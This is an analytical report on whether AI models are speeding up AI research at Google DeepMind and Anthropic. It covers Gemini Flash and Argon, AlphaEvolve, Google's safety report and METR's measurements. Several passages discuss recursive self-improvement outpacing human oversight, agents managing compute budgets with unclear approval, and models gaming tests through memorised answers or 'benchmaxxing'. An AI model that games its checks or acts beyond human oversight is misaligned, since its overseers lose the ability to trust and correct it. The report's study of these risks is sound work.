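Experiments on small models also take fewer resources. According to Shao, people told the Wall Street Journal that several teams could test different approaches to Flash in parallel. 虎嗅网 adds that each change to a Pro model takes many chips and coordination between teams. If every experiment had a 10% chance of finding a worthwhile improvement, and Google could run ten on Flash with the resources needed for one on Pro, the chance of at least one success would be 65% for Flash and 10% for Pro. Flash would then improve much faster, even with the same researchers and AI tools.

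Google had good reasons to focus on Flash. Programmers and businesses were sending more work to its models, which processed about 22 billion tokens a minute through the API in the second quarter of 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Computing power was scarce, so a better cheap model was valuable. With no new Pro model to sell, Google also had a reason to release each improvement to Flash as soon as it was ready. This shortens the gaps between releases even if the underlying pace of improvement stays the same.

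Google's push on coding explains some of the pattern in the scores. Google formed the coding team in April and also recorded how some employees wrote code, so that it could train Gemini on the recordings. 新智元, citing Business Insider, attributes the recording plan to Brin. This human help could raise coding scores without any self-improvement.

Between 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, the coding scores rose, but the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, slipped from 45.7% to 45.4%. The previous release, 3.7 Flash, had improved more broadly, rising from 22% to 34% on reading expert PDF documents and from 85.1% to 90.7% on legal work. A focus on coding could roughly explain this pattern, but so could a working self-improvement loop, because such loops work best where a computer can check the answers. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

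### Argon quota instead of chips

A post on X by Vihan Jain, who leads the RSI work on Gemini, is more informative about what a model does in the process. In 凤凰网's translation, Jain wrote that you know the flywheel has moved into a new gear when post-training teams ask for Argon quota where they used to ask for raw chips. A team can use chips to run its own training and experiments, but with Argon quota, an allowance for using the model, it can have Argon do part of the work.

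Running Argon used part of Google's limited supply of chips, so having it do work for the researchers did not end the shortage of computing power. The teams presumably still needed chips for training.

The change Jain described suggests that Argon was useful, because a team with limited computing power would be unlikely to ask for Argon unless it expected the model to help more than extra experiments of its own. But Jain gave no figures in the post, and he was promoting his own project. The teams may also have been following management's wishes, since Brin was pressing Google to use its models more.

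### How a model helps with post-training

Google doesn't explain in its model cards how its researchers and Argon divide this work, but the general methods are well known. To see where a model fits in, suppose a team wants the next Gemini to be better at fixing bugs.

Argon can mass-produce the training tasks the team needs. It starts with a working program, introduces a fault, describes the symptoms as a user might, and writes tests that fail on the faulty version and pass on the original. A computer can check both conditions, which removes many bad tasks before anyone reads them. The researchers decide which skills the next model needs and how many tasks to devote to each. They also have to notice when a test measures the wrong thing. For example, if a test tries only three inputs, a model can pass by memorising three answers, and training will then reinforce that behaviour.

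For training examples, Argon can use its own solutions that pass the tests. A smaller model can learn a lot by copying them. A successor that is already as good as Argon gains much less from copying and has to learn mostly from its own attempts, through reinforcement learning.

That works only if the tasks have the right difficulty. A common method has the model attempt the same task several times and strengthens whatever the better attempts did. When all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, there is nothing to compare. If the model solves a task with probability *p* and makes *n* attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

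1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 94% on a task the model solves 30% of the time, but only 8% on one it solves 1% of the time. Argon can find tasks that have become too easy and make them harder, or break up those that are still too hard. Each new generation needs harder tasks than the last, and people may struggle to write enough of them. The researchers still decide which data they may use and how much of the training should rely on model-written material.

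Programs are easy to grade because they either pass their tests or don't. If the team also wants the model to explain its repairs clearly, tests can't grade the explanations, but Argon can mark them against written criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that the model makes 16 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks, and that a person needs two minutes to mark each explanation. Marking all 1.6 million would take over 53,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work for one person. A post-training team might therefore want a great deal of Argon quota.

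People write the criteria and compare a sample of Argon's marks with their own. This check matters because training reinforces whatever the grader wrongly rewards. If Argon gives too much credit to confident explanations, its successor will learn to sound confident. The successor may then grade the model after it and pass on the same bias, which becomes harder to catch as the explanations grow more persuasive.

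The team also has to try different training recipes. An agent can write the code for an experiment, start the run, restart it after a crash and compare the results with earlier runs. It can also propose the next experiment, which is closer to research. Google DeepMind published a testimonial from the makers of Qualia, an automated AI researcher, who praised Argon's novel ideas and found it 1.5 times as fast as comparable models on their own research tasks, at a quarter of the cost per task. Google selected the testimonial, so it is weak evidence of how good the ideas were. A cheaper model would also be useful inside Google, because it could try more ideas on the same chips.

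The researchers judge whether an improvement is real. A recipe may score two points higher by chance, or while damaging an ability that no test covers. A short trial on a small model can also be misleading, and somebody has to decide which recipes deserve a full-scale run.

Agents may also be taking over part of that decision. By late November, they controlled some of the computing power Google used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). How much this matters depends on how large a share they control. An agent with a fixed allowance for small trials saves its team some requests and waiting, but one that could commit thousands of chips to a main training run would be making one of the most expensive decisions in the process.

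## AlphaEvolve: a measured case of Gemini speeding up its own training

Google has an earlier and better-documented example of Gemini helping to train Gemini. On 14 May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. AlphaEvolve improved part of the software that trains Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google measured this small gain, whereas Brin gave no figure in October 2026 for the joint work of researchers and models.

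### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, a white paper dated two days after the announcement, describe a search modelled on evolution. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives any version of the program a score. The rest runs automatically:

1. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version of the program from a database and puts it into a prompt, along with other good versions and their scores.
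2. Gemini proposes a change, usually by naming some lines of code and what should replace them.
3. AlphaEvolve makes the change and runs the test on the new version.
4. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the most promising versions become the starting points for further changes.

The database also keeps a variety of programs, because a weaker early version may lead to better programs than the best early version would. When the researchers switched off the evolution and gave Gemini the original program every time, the results were clearly worse.

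At the time, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro to add fewer but better ones. Most of the ideas can be bad without doing much harm, since testing weeds them out. To save computing time, AlphaEvolve gives each candidate a small, quick test first and harder ones only if it does well. Thousands of proposals are enough for a typical search, and testing a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing.

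### Cutting up a matrix multiplication

The program that AlphaEvolve improved for Gemini helps multiply matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Neural networks do this constantly. Big matrices don't fit in a chip's small, fast memory, so the chip keeps them in a larger, slower memory and works through them in pieces called tiles.

The size of the tiles strongly affects how much data the chip has to fetch from slow memory. When a chip multiplies two *N* × *N* matrices using *T* × *T* tiles, the answer consists of (*N*/*T*)² tiles, and for each of these the chip fetches *N*/*T* pairs of tiles from slow memory. Each pair holds 2*T*² numbers, so the chip fetches 2*N*³/*T* numbers in total. Doubling *T* halves this traffic, as long as the tiles still fit in the fast memory. In practice, the best tile size also depends on the type of chip, the shape of the matrices and the calculations before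 and after.

Google's engineers could choose the tiles by running an automatic search for every new matrix shape, which interrupted the researchers' work, or by writing a general rule by hand, which was slow and required deep knowledge of the hardware. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule, scoring each candidate by the actual running time it produced on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

Novikov and colleagues took two precautions that made this score hard to cheat. They collected matrix shapes from real use and kept half of them out of the search to check whether the new rule worked on shapes it had not been fitted to. They also let AlphaEvolve change only how the chip divided the work, so no version could win by getting wrong answers quickly.

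With the new rule, the kernel (a small program specialised for one operation on a chip) ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule. Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%, and Google put the rule into regular use.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The 1% reduction in Gemini's training time came from the tiles, not from this method.

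### Why 23% became 1%

If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, it then takes *p*/*s*. The share of the total time saved is

*p* − *p*/*s* = *p*(1 − 1/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law again, written for time saved instead of speed-up. A kernel that is 23% faster has *s* = 1.23, so it takes about 18.7% less time. If that saved 1% of the training run, the kernel must have taken up about 0.01/0.187, or 5.3%, of the run. The estimate is rough because Google rounded its figures. A true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between 2.7% and 8%.

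The other 95% of the run took as long as before. Even reducing the kernel's time to zero would have saved only 5.3%. A second speedup of the same size would save a little less than the first, about 0.8%, because the kernel now makes up a smaller part of the run.

A 1% saving would end a 100-day training run one day sooner. Google would need 69 such savings, none interfering with the others, to halve the training time, and training is only one part of the work on a new model. The saving is still well worth having, since ending a run on 10,000 chips one day sooner would free 10,000 days of chip time for other experiments.

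AlphaEvolve saved the engineers proportionally much more time. Novikov and colleagues reported that it cut several months of work to days, while Google DeepMind wrote "weeks" instead of months in its announcement. Neither account gives the hours behind the estimate or specifies whether it includes setting up the search, so this figure is much less certain than the 1%. The same formula applies to this saving. If nobody was waiting for the new kernel, finishing it months earlier would not have brought the next Gemini forward, though the engineers could have used the time for something else.

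Google also reported uses of AlphaEvolve that help AI development less directly. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers otherwise idle computing capacity equal to 0.7% of the total in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary parts of a circuit in a future TPU, although Google's ordinary design software independently found the same improvement.

### How much the gain feeds back

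Gemini 2.0 found the rule, and later Gemini models train faster because of it, so one generation helped build the next. For the process to be self-reinforcing, the next generation also has to be better at finding such rules.

There is some evidence for that second part. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse at finding matrix algorithms when they replaced its mix of models with a single small one, and that it keeps improving as its underlying model improves. A stronger Gemini should therefore improve AlphaEvolve.

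A faster kernel shortens Gemini's training but doesn't make the model more capable. Google could use the time saved for 1% more training, but this would hardly improve the finished model, so the next AlphaEvolve would be hardly better than the last. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and wrote that each round of feedback took months.

The white paper also suggests a more direct route, distilling AlphaEvolve's results into the next generation of Gemini, but only as a possible next step. AlphaEvolve often reaches answers that Gemini can't reach alone, because it can try thousands of versions and learn from the scores. A new model trained on those answers might produce similar ones with less searching, and AlphaEvolve could then start its next search from a better starting point.

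### What an automatic score leaves out

AlphaEvolve needs a test that a computer can run thousands of times. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes an almost ideal case. Mathematicians want to find omega, a number that expresses how fast the work of multiplying matrices has to grow as the matrices get bigger. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that calculates an upper limit for omega. Each version ran for about five hours on one chip, and a lower limit was a better result. The researchers then recalculated the result with exact fractions, because rounding errors could have made it look better than it was.

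Some research on AI training also fits this pattern. The white paper illustrates the method with a program that trains a small image classifier. AlphaEvolve may change the network's design and training method, and the score includes the classifier's accuracy. But full training runs of a model like Gemini are too expensive to repeat thousands of times to compare ideas.

Choosing what to work on is even harder to automate this way. Suppose a team has to decide whether the next Gemini should get better at programming or at reading long documents. It could score each option by the expected gain on some benchmark, but choosing the benchmark would already settle most of the decision. The value of a research direction also depends on what customers want and what the team learns along the way, and may not be clear for a year. In a diagram by Novikov and colleagues, a human defines the "What?" and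 AlphaEvolve works out the "How?".

The "What?" can take a long time to specify. According to the announcement, most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up, but those problems were already clearly defined. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts put many months of effort into working out the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only when they saw the first results. If this also happens in Google's AI research, people's time may limit how fast the loop runs, even when the search itself takes only days.

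AlphaEvolve can already use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to test for, such as a program's simplicity. Novikov and colleagues proposed that models could also assess high-level ideas before AlphaEvolve tries them out in code. They had not optimised the system for this kind of evaluation, which would let it work on a wider range of problems but make its scores less reliable.

### Hassabis and Brin in May 2025

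Six days after the announcement, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis on stage at I/O, Google's annual developer conference, and Brin joined them as a surprise guest. Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether AlphaEvolve meant he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. Hassabis replied, "No, not an uncontrolled one," and called the system "an interesting first experiment" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*).

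Hassabis agreed that discovering a self-improvement loop could speed up AI progress. He pointed to AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had taught itself chess and Go from scratch in less than 24 hours. But those games have fixed rules and a clear winner, he said, and the real world is "far messier and far more complex". It remained to be seen whether the approach could work more generally. AlphaEvolve had moved beyond games to useful engineering, but only on problems where it is similarly clear which solution is better.

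Brin did not comment on AlphaEvolve. Kantrowitz immediately went on to ask him why he had returned to Google, and The Singju Post's full transcript contains no later remark by Brin about AlphaEvolve. Earlier in the conversation, Brin had guessed that better algorithms would matter even more for AI than more computing power. His example was simulating how bodies move under gravity, where he said better methods had historically produced larger gains than faster computers.

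This view helps explain why he found self-improvement so promising, since models can search for algorithms but can't make chips. The gain from AlphaEvolve was among the smaller ones he had in mind. It let Google do the same training calculations a little faster, whereas a new training method might produce an equally capable model with half the calculations. At the end of the interview, Brin predicted AGI before 2030, and Hassabis predicted it just after 2030.

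A year later, in May 2026, Hassabis told Axios that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on recursive self-improvement and that it would bring clear gains in research speed.

### AlphaEvolve in 2026

By then Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, described the chip work as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". This loop is slow because a new chip often takes years to design.

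The review also mentions work on building blocks for neural networks and on generating training data. Both could matter more for self-improvement than faster kernels, but Google DeepMind gives no figures for either, and no new figure for Gemini's training time. The 1% saving from 2025 is not a measure of how much AlphaEvolve contributes now, and there may have been many more savings of that size.

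Some of Google's customers reported far larger gains. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality, after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. By the formula for partial speed-ups, the steps that AlphaEvolve improved must have taken at least half of Klarna's training time, ten times the Gemini kernel's share. Klarna's engineers credited deep changes to the design that none of them would have tried.

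Google chose this example to advertise a product, and Klarna's software probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which specialists had been tuning for years. Still, the example shows that the 1% reflects the narrow target Google gave AlphaEvolve in Gemini's case, not a limit on what the method can do. AlphaEvolve can work on a whole training process when that process is small enough to test thousands of times.

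Customers who use AlphaEvolve still have to supply the starting program and the scoring test. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its software by 15–20%. Its director of engineering, Dmitrii Batkovich, said, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

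## Google's safety report on Argon: no significant acceleration

On 13 October 2026, the day before it shared the roundtable, Google published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up its AI research. The assessment is part of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same day as a blog post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The assessment's main finding was that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). The lab also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people stayed involved.

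### Why a safety report covers research speed

Google looks for acceleration because very fast AI progress could be dangerous in itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which assessed an earlier flagship model, described a future in which AI improves too quickly for human oversight and governance to respond. If a company made a new model every month instead of every year, its safety staff would have one month to find each model's faults before the next arrived. Governments, which often take years to pass a law, would fall even further behind.

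"FSF" stands for Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the lab's rules for managing severe risks from its models. It centers on critical capability levels, thresholds of ability that call for extra precautions. The lab set separate levels for accelerating and automating AI research because either could raise the risk without the other. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive accelerates research without replacing anyone. Agents that do a whole team's job at the team's old pace automate research without accelerating it, but fewer people then know how the next model was developed.

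The lab admitted that its scenarios were abstract, uncertain and novel, and outside experts disagree about how seriously to take them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, based on a July 2025 expert workshop, reports that some observers think the growing use of AI in research is leading to full automation, with rapid progress that people may struggle to understand or control. It reports that others see this use as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers have always used.

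### A steady index and an unusually good model

Google DeepMind tracks its progress with an internal capability index, which combines many test results into one score. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), a news account of the safety report, the index had risen at a steady rate. If models were making research as a whole faster and faster, the index should gain more each month than the month before.

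Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and more organisational investment. The computing power explanation is easy to believe. In July Google had called Gemini 4 its most ambitious pre-training run yet, and a person familiar with the model told Bloomberg that it was very large, according to 华尔街见闻's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* (2026).

Organisational investment is harder to separate from the contribution of AI. Google formed a coding team in April and changed the lab's leadership in August, and neither step required help from a model. But if Brin moved resources to RSI, as Cai's source claimed, that was also an organisational investment, and any gains from it would come partly from the people and partly from the agents they built.

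A single model above the trend line can't show whether research has sped up. Suppose the index normally rises by 4 points a quarter and Argon came out 4 points above the trend. If a bigger training run gave Google a one-off gain, later models would stay about 4 points above the old line. If research now ran twice as fast, the gap would grow to 8 points in the next quarter and 12 in the one after. New flagships are rare and expensive, so it may take a while to find out which happened. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the computing cost of one frontier training run at up to $400 million.

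A jump in public scores can easily look like acceleration. Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many companies, gave Argon 53 points on its Intelligence Index, 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Models compared | Time between them | Gain in points | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Pro to 3.8 Flash | 195 days | 11 | 1.7 |
| 3.8 Flash to Argon | 28 days | 12 | 13 |
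| 3.1 Pro to Argon | 223 days | 23 | 3.1 |

Google gained more in four weeks than in the previous six months, but its research had not become seven times as fast. The four-week gain is the difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small, cheap model, and Argon, a large one that had been in training since at least July. The figure for the whole period compares two flagships, so it is a better measure of Google's pace.

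These scores also depend on how many tokens a model uses. Argon averaged 62,000 tokens per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the same score with 27,000. The tests also change. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.7 Flash 56 points in August, but by the end of September the newer 3.8 Flash had only 41, presumably because the company had switched to a harder version of its index. Google would have to avoid or correct for such changes to get a reliable trend from its own index.

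The research group Epoch AI tests for acceleration more carefully. It fits several curves to past scores, such as a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, and checks which best predicts scores it had left out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress across the industry. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. So even a clear upward bend in Google's index would not prove that AI was doing the research, because a new idea from people can have the same effect.

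A steady line doesn't prove that the models didn't help, either. Google compared its pace with its own past, not with what it would have achieved without AI. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, and progress would have slowed by 10% this year if people had worked without AI. If the models offset that slowdown exactly, the index would rise as steadily as before, and Google could truthfully report no acceleration.

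### Who writes the code

AI writes about 75% of Google's new code, the clearest sign that it has automated part of the work. Google counts code that AI generates and developers then review. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives 25% for October 2024 and 50% for autumn 2025, so the share tripled in less than two years. If writing code were the main limit on AI progress, the capability index should have risen faster after a change of that size. The comparison is loose, though, because much of Google's code runs products such as Search and Maps and is unrelated to training Gemini.

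The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the share of work it does. For decades, programmers have used compilers, programs that turn a few readable lines into the many simple instructions a chip can follow. Measured by instructions, compilers produced nearly all software long before language models existed, but people still decided what each program should do.

A more relevant Google figure, according to Decrypt, is that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. AI completed the other 12% or so without that kind of help, though a person still had to review the code before it went in. Google therefore can't have counted review as steering or contributing, or the figure would be 100%.

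The two percentages have different units, because one counts code and the other counts changes, which can be one line long or thousands. If they had the same units, at least 63% of the work (75 + 88 − 100) would be both written by AI and steered by a person. Typically, a programmer would tell an agent what to build, look at the attempt, and ask for corrections, which is AI-assisted development. A closed loop would need far more than 12% of changes to be unsteered, so a rise in that share would be more informative about RSI than a further rise in the 75% of code written by AI.

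Human review limits how much time AI can save. Google had reported that engineers using Argon submitted over 35% more agent-written code. If they spent no more time reviewing it in total, they had about 26% less time for each line. They could keep up by reading less carefully or by having another model check some of the code, but they would then understand less of the software that trains the next Gemini.

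404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes staff jokes that the AI is bad at programming and makes their jobs harder. Memes are weak evidence about average productivity, but generated code counts toward the 75% even if a programmer spends an afternoon repairing it.

AI has saved Google a lot of time on some large jobs. The Decoder mentions a complex code migration that agents and developers finished six times as fast as a year earlier. In a migration, the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, but researchers testing a training method have no finished version to copy.

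Google also let some Google DeepMind employees use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Any time it saved them helped build Gemini sooner, but this doesn't count as Gemini improving itself because the help came from a competitor's model.

### Doubts about Argon's scores

A capability index depends on the tests behind it, and some Google employees thought Argon's scores made it look better than it was. Bloomberg reported their doubts on 30 September, the day Google announced the model. People with direct knowledge of the work said Argon did well on widely used benchmarks but less well when employees gave it real tasks, and that it struggled with some programming, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现* (2026). One source singled out front-end design, which determines how an app or website looks and responds to users.

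Two people familiar with the model told Bloomberg that it seemed to be a product of "benchmaxxing", which means building a model to score well on tests rather than to be useful. Edwin Chen, founder of the start-up Surge AI, compared this to a parent boasting about a child's SAT result. 华尔街见闻 adds that customers encourage the practice because they often choose a model by its benchmark scores.

Google said the claims were inaccurate and stood by the model's performance, as Schoon (2026) reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*. It referred Bloomberg to remarks Kavukcuoglu had made at a conference the week before, when he expressed full trust in his team and said Google was certainly at the frontier. He said this before the story came out, so it hardly answered the specific complaints. A Google employee familiar with the model's development gave a better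 answer, saying that the company had tested the model rigorously, denying that it did badly on messy, real programming tasks, and describing a general consensus inside Google that Gemini 4 was a frontier model.

Both sides rely on anonymous insiders, and both could be right about different tasks. The complaint about front-end design matters little for AI research, because software for training models doesn't depend on it, but weakness in other programming would matter more. Vihan Jain's post about post-training teams asking for Argon quota suggests that at least some researchers found the model useful in their own work.

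The suspicion about benchmarks applies to the whole industry. *State of play of AI progress*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that labs treat popular tests as training goals. Leading models score between 0 and 5% on new tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, but soon afterwards, models whose training may have included similar material score above 20%. Such a rise reflects both real ability and preparation for the test, and a company can reduce the effect of preparation by keeping some of its tests private.

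If preparation raised Argon's scores, some of its lead over Google's trend was not real, and the case for acceleration is even weaker. An index can also miss progress. A model that had become much better at choosing which experiments to run would be much more useful to the people building its successor, but it might score no higher on programming and exam questions.

### Comparing the report with Brin's claim

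The report and Brin agree that researchers and models share the work at Google. Neither described a closed loop.

Brin's remarks and the report may conflict on speed. Brin said that AI development inside Google was speeding up, but he didn't say what was getting faster. The report contradicts him only if he meant that the models were making Google's overall progress much faster, and even then there are several ways to reconcile the two, at least partly.

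The best-supported explanation is that Brin was describing faster steps while the report measured the whole process. As an illustration, suppose coding takes up 30% of the research cycle and AI makes it four times as fast. By the formula for partial speed-ups, the whole cycle then runs

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/4) ≈ 1.3 times as fast.

A 12-month cycle would shrink to a little over 9 months. Programmers would feel that their work had changed completely, but the company's progress would change much less.

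The example assumes that AI speeds up every part of coding equally, which is generous. If writing code takes 20% of the cycle and reviewing it takes 10%, making only the writing four times as fast makes the whole cycle about 1.18 times as fast. If the extra code also makes review take 50% longer, the cycle is only about 1.11 times as fast. This version is more realistic because Google requires human review. In a measured case of the same effect, AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

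Even so, many people would call a speed-up of 1.3 times significant. Either Google's real gain was smaller, or it was too recent to show in the data. If the index normally rises by 4 points a quarter, research that runs 1.3 times as fast would add only about 1.2 extra points in the first quarter. Nobody could detect that if individual models often land 3 points above or below the trend. After two years the extra gain would be almost 10 points, which would be easy to see. Brin described a beginning, and Google had credited agent loops with improving a Gemini model only as recently as September, so a real but undetectable effect is quite possible. If so, the index should start to rise faster in Google's later safety reports.

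Timing could also explain some of the difference. Google assessed Argon, a finished model, whereas Brin was talking about its successor. Any help that Argon gave its successor would appear only in the successor's scores. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called RSI a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International. That would fit a real change during the autumn. But Brin's examples were the Flash models, which Google had all released at least five weeks before the safety report, so it had some time to notice if they had made its research much faster overall.

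The two statements also had different audiences. Regulators and safety researchers read safety reports, and Google had a reason to be cautious in its report because a finding of strong acceleration would have invited demands for more precautions. Brin had a reason to be enthusiastic in the video, since customers, investors and possible recruits watch videos about a new flagship. When Bloomberg reported the employees' doubts about Argon, Alphabet's shares lost their gains for the day.

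Readers can't easily correct for either incentive. The safety report has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none for AI research. An outside tester would need Google's internal records to check the finding on acceleration. Still, the report is better evidence about speed than Brin's remarks, because Google based its finding on a trend and on counts of code changes, while Brin gave no figures.

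Different audiences can't be the whole explanation, because senior people at Google have also spoken of automated research when addressing governments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They said it was hard to predict how much automation would accelerate progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The signatories were warning about what might come next, so Google could agree with them and still find no significant acceleration so far.

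## What Google DeepMind's chief, Anthropic and OpenAI say

In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in Gemini's progress and the lab's growing capabilities, and linked it to faster releases, according to The News International. Almost seven weeks earlier, Google had reported no significant acceleration of its AI research.

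According to *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would not withdraw human supervision entirely, to prevent systems more capable than people from getting out of control. That promise sets a low minimum, because Google could keep it by having one manager approve each finished model instead of a team check every experiment.

Ten days earlier, Kavukcuoglu had said on Google DeepMind's podcast that the lab was still far from a complete cycle of RSI. Radar Digital reports both statements. The two are consistent if he was talking about AI-assisted development in the interview and about the complete cycle on the podcast.

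Kavukcuoglu's claim still goes further than Brin's. Brin said in October that researchers and models had started working together, whereas Kavukcuoglu said this kind of work had already produced results. Google has not disclosed how much of the recent gains came from automated research, so outsiders can't check his claim.

### Four Gemini 4 models in 36 days

The Gemini 4 releases are the only publicly visible part of the claim. In 羅's description, the three models that followed Argon look like a product range. Carbon is for hard problems that need long reasoning, and Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks. Neon sits between them, and Google sells it for complex programming and business work. Four releases in five weeks therefore don't amount to four rounds of self-improvement.

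The gap between releases also depends on how many projects a lab runs at once. If each model takes *D* months and the lab keeps *n* evenly staggered projects going, it releases a model every *D*/*n* months. For example, a lab with four staggered 12-month projects releases a model every three months, although each takes a year to make. *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026), a German article based on The Decoder's summary of the podcast, reports that Google teams were already working on Gemini's next generations in parallel.

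Timing one stage of the work from start to finish would be more informative. A partial estimate is possible for Argon. According to Schock, Kavukcuoglu said in September that Gemini 4 was in an early phase of post-training and that he hoped to release it well before the end of the year. Argon was available to everyone by 13 October, so the rest of its post-training and testing took about six weeks at most. Post-training is also where Vihan Jain saw demand for Argon's help inside Google. But the six-week figure is hard to interpret without one for an earlier flagship, and a company that has fallen behind its rivals may simply decide to stop sooner.

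### Agents with their own computing budget

Kavukcuoglu said on the podcast that agents control some of the computing power for the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, adds that the agents choose the experiments and manage the budgets. Schock writes that the agents also evaluate the results.

These articles are all based on the same podcast, so they report a single statement by one executive. The statement is fairly credible, because Kavukcuoglu runs the lab and admitted in the same conversation that full recursive self-improvement was far off.

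Google hasn't said how large the agents' share is, and the figure could mislead anyway because small trials use little computing power. A lab might spend 95% of its computing power on a few large training runs planned by people, and 5% on thousands of small trials planned by agents. The agents would then choose nearly all the experiments, and people would still plan the large runs, but mostly from ideas that agents had already picked out.

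Faisal notes that it is also unclear which experiments the agents may run, what approval they need and how often people review their work. These details determine whether an agent is an assistant that needs permission for every trial or is running a small closed loop, working unsupervised for, say, a month within a budget that people set. Kavukcuoglu described each Gemini generation as a hand-built one-off with no fixed recipe, which suggests that people still make many of the larger design decisions.

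### Anthropic's measured speed-up

Anthropic has published more figures than Google. In May it said that its model Claude had written 80% of the code it merged into its software, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Like Google's figures, these measure code production rather than the pace of progress.

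Anthropic also let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, look for end-to-end acceleration. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

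METR tracked Anthropic's progress with the company's version of a capability index developed by Epoch AI. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The statistical margin on this estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1, which would be hardly any change, to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic's models may have improved less on messier work.

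Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at a model called Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Argon's score above Google's trend line could likewise reflect either a single jump or an acceleration. For Anthropic, METR could also include unreleased models. With the newest of these, the estimate rose to 1.9, from 1.7 in one of the company's own documents, and a single jump no longer explained the pattern well.

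METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

Readers can't fully check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

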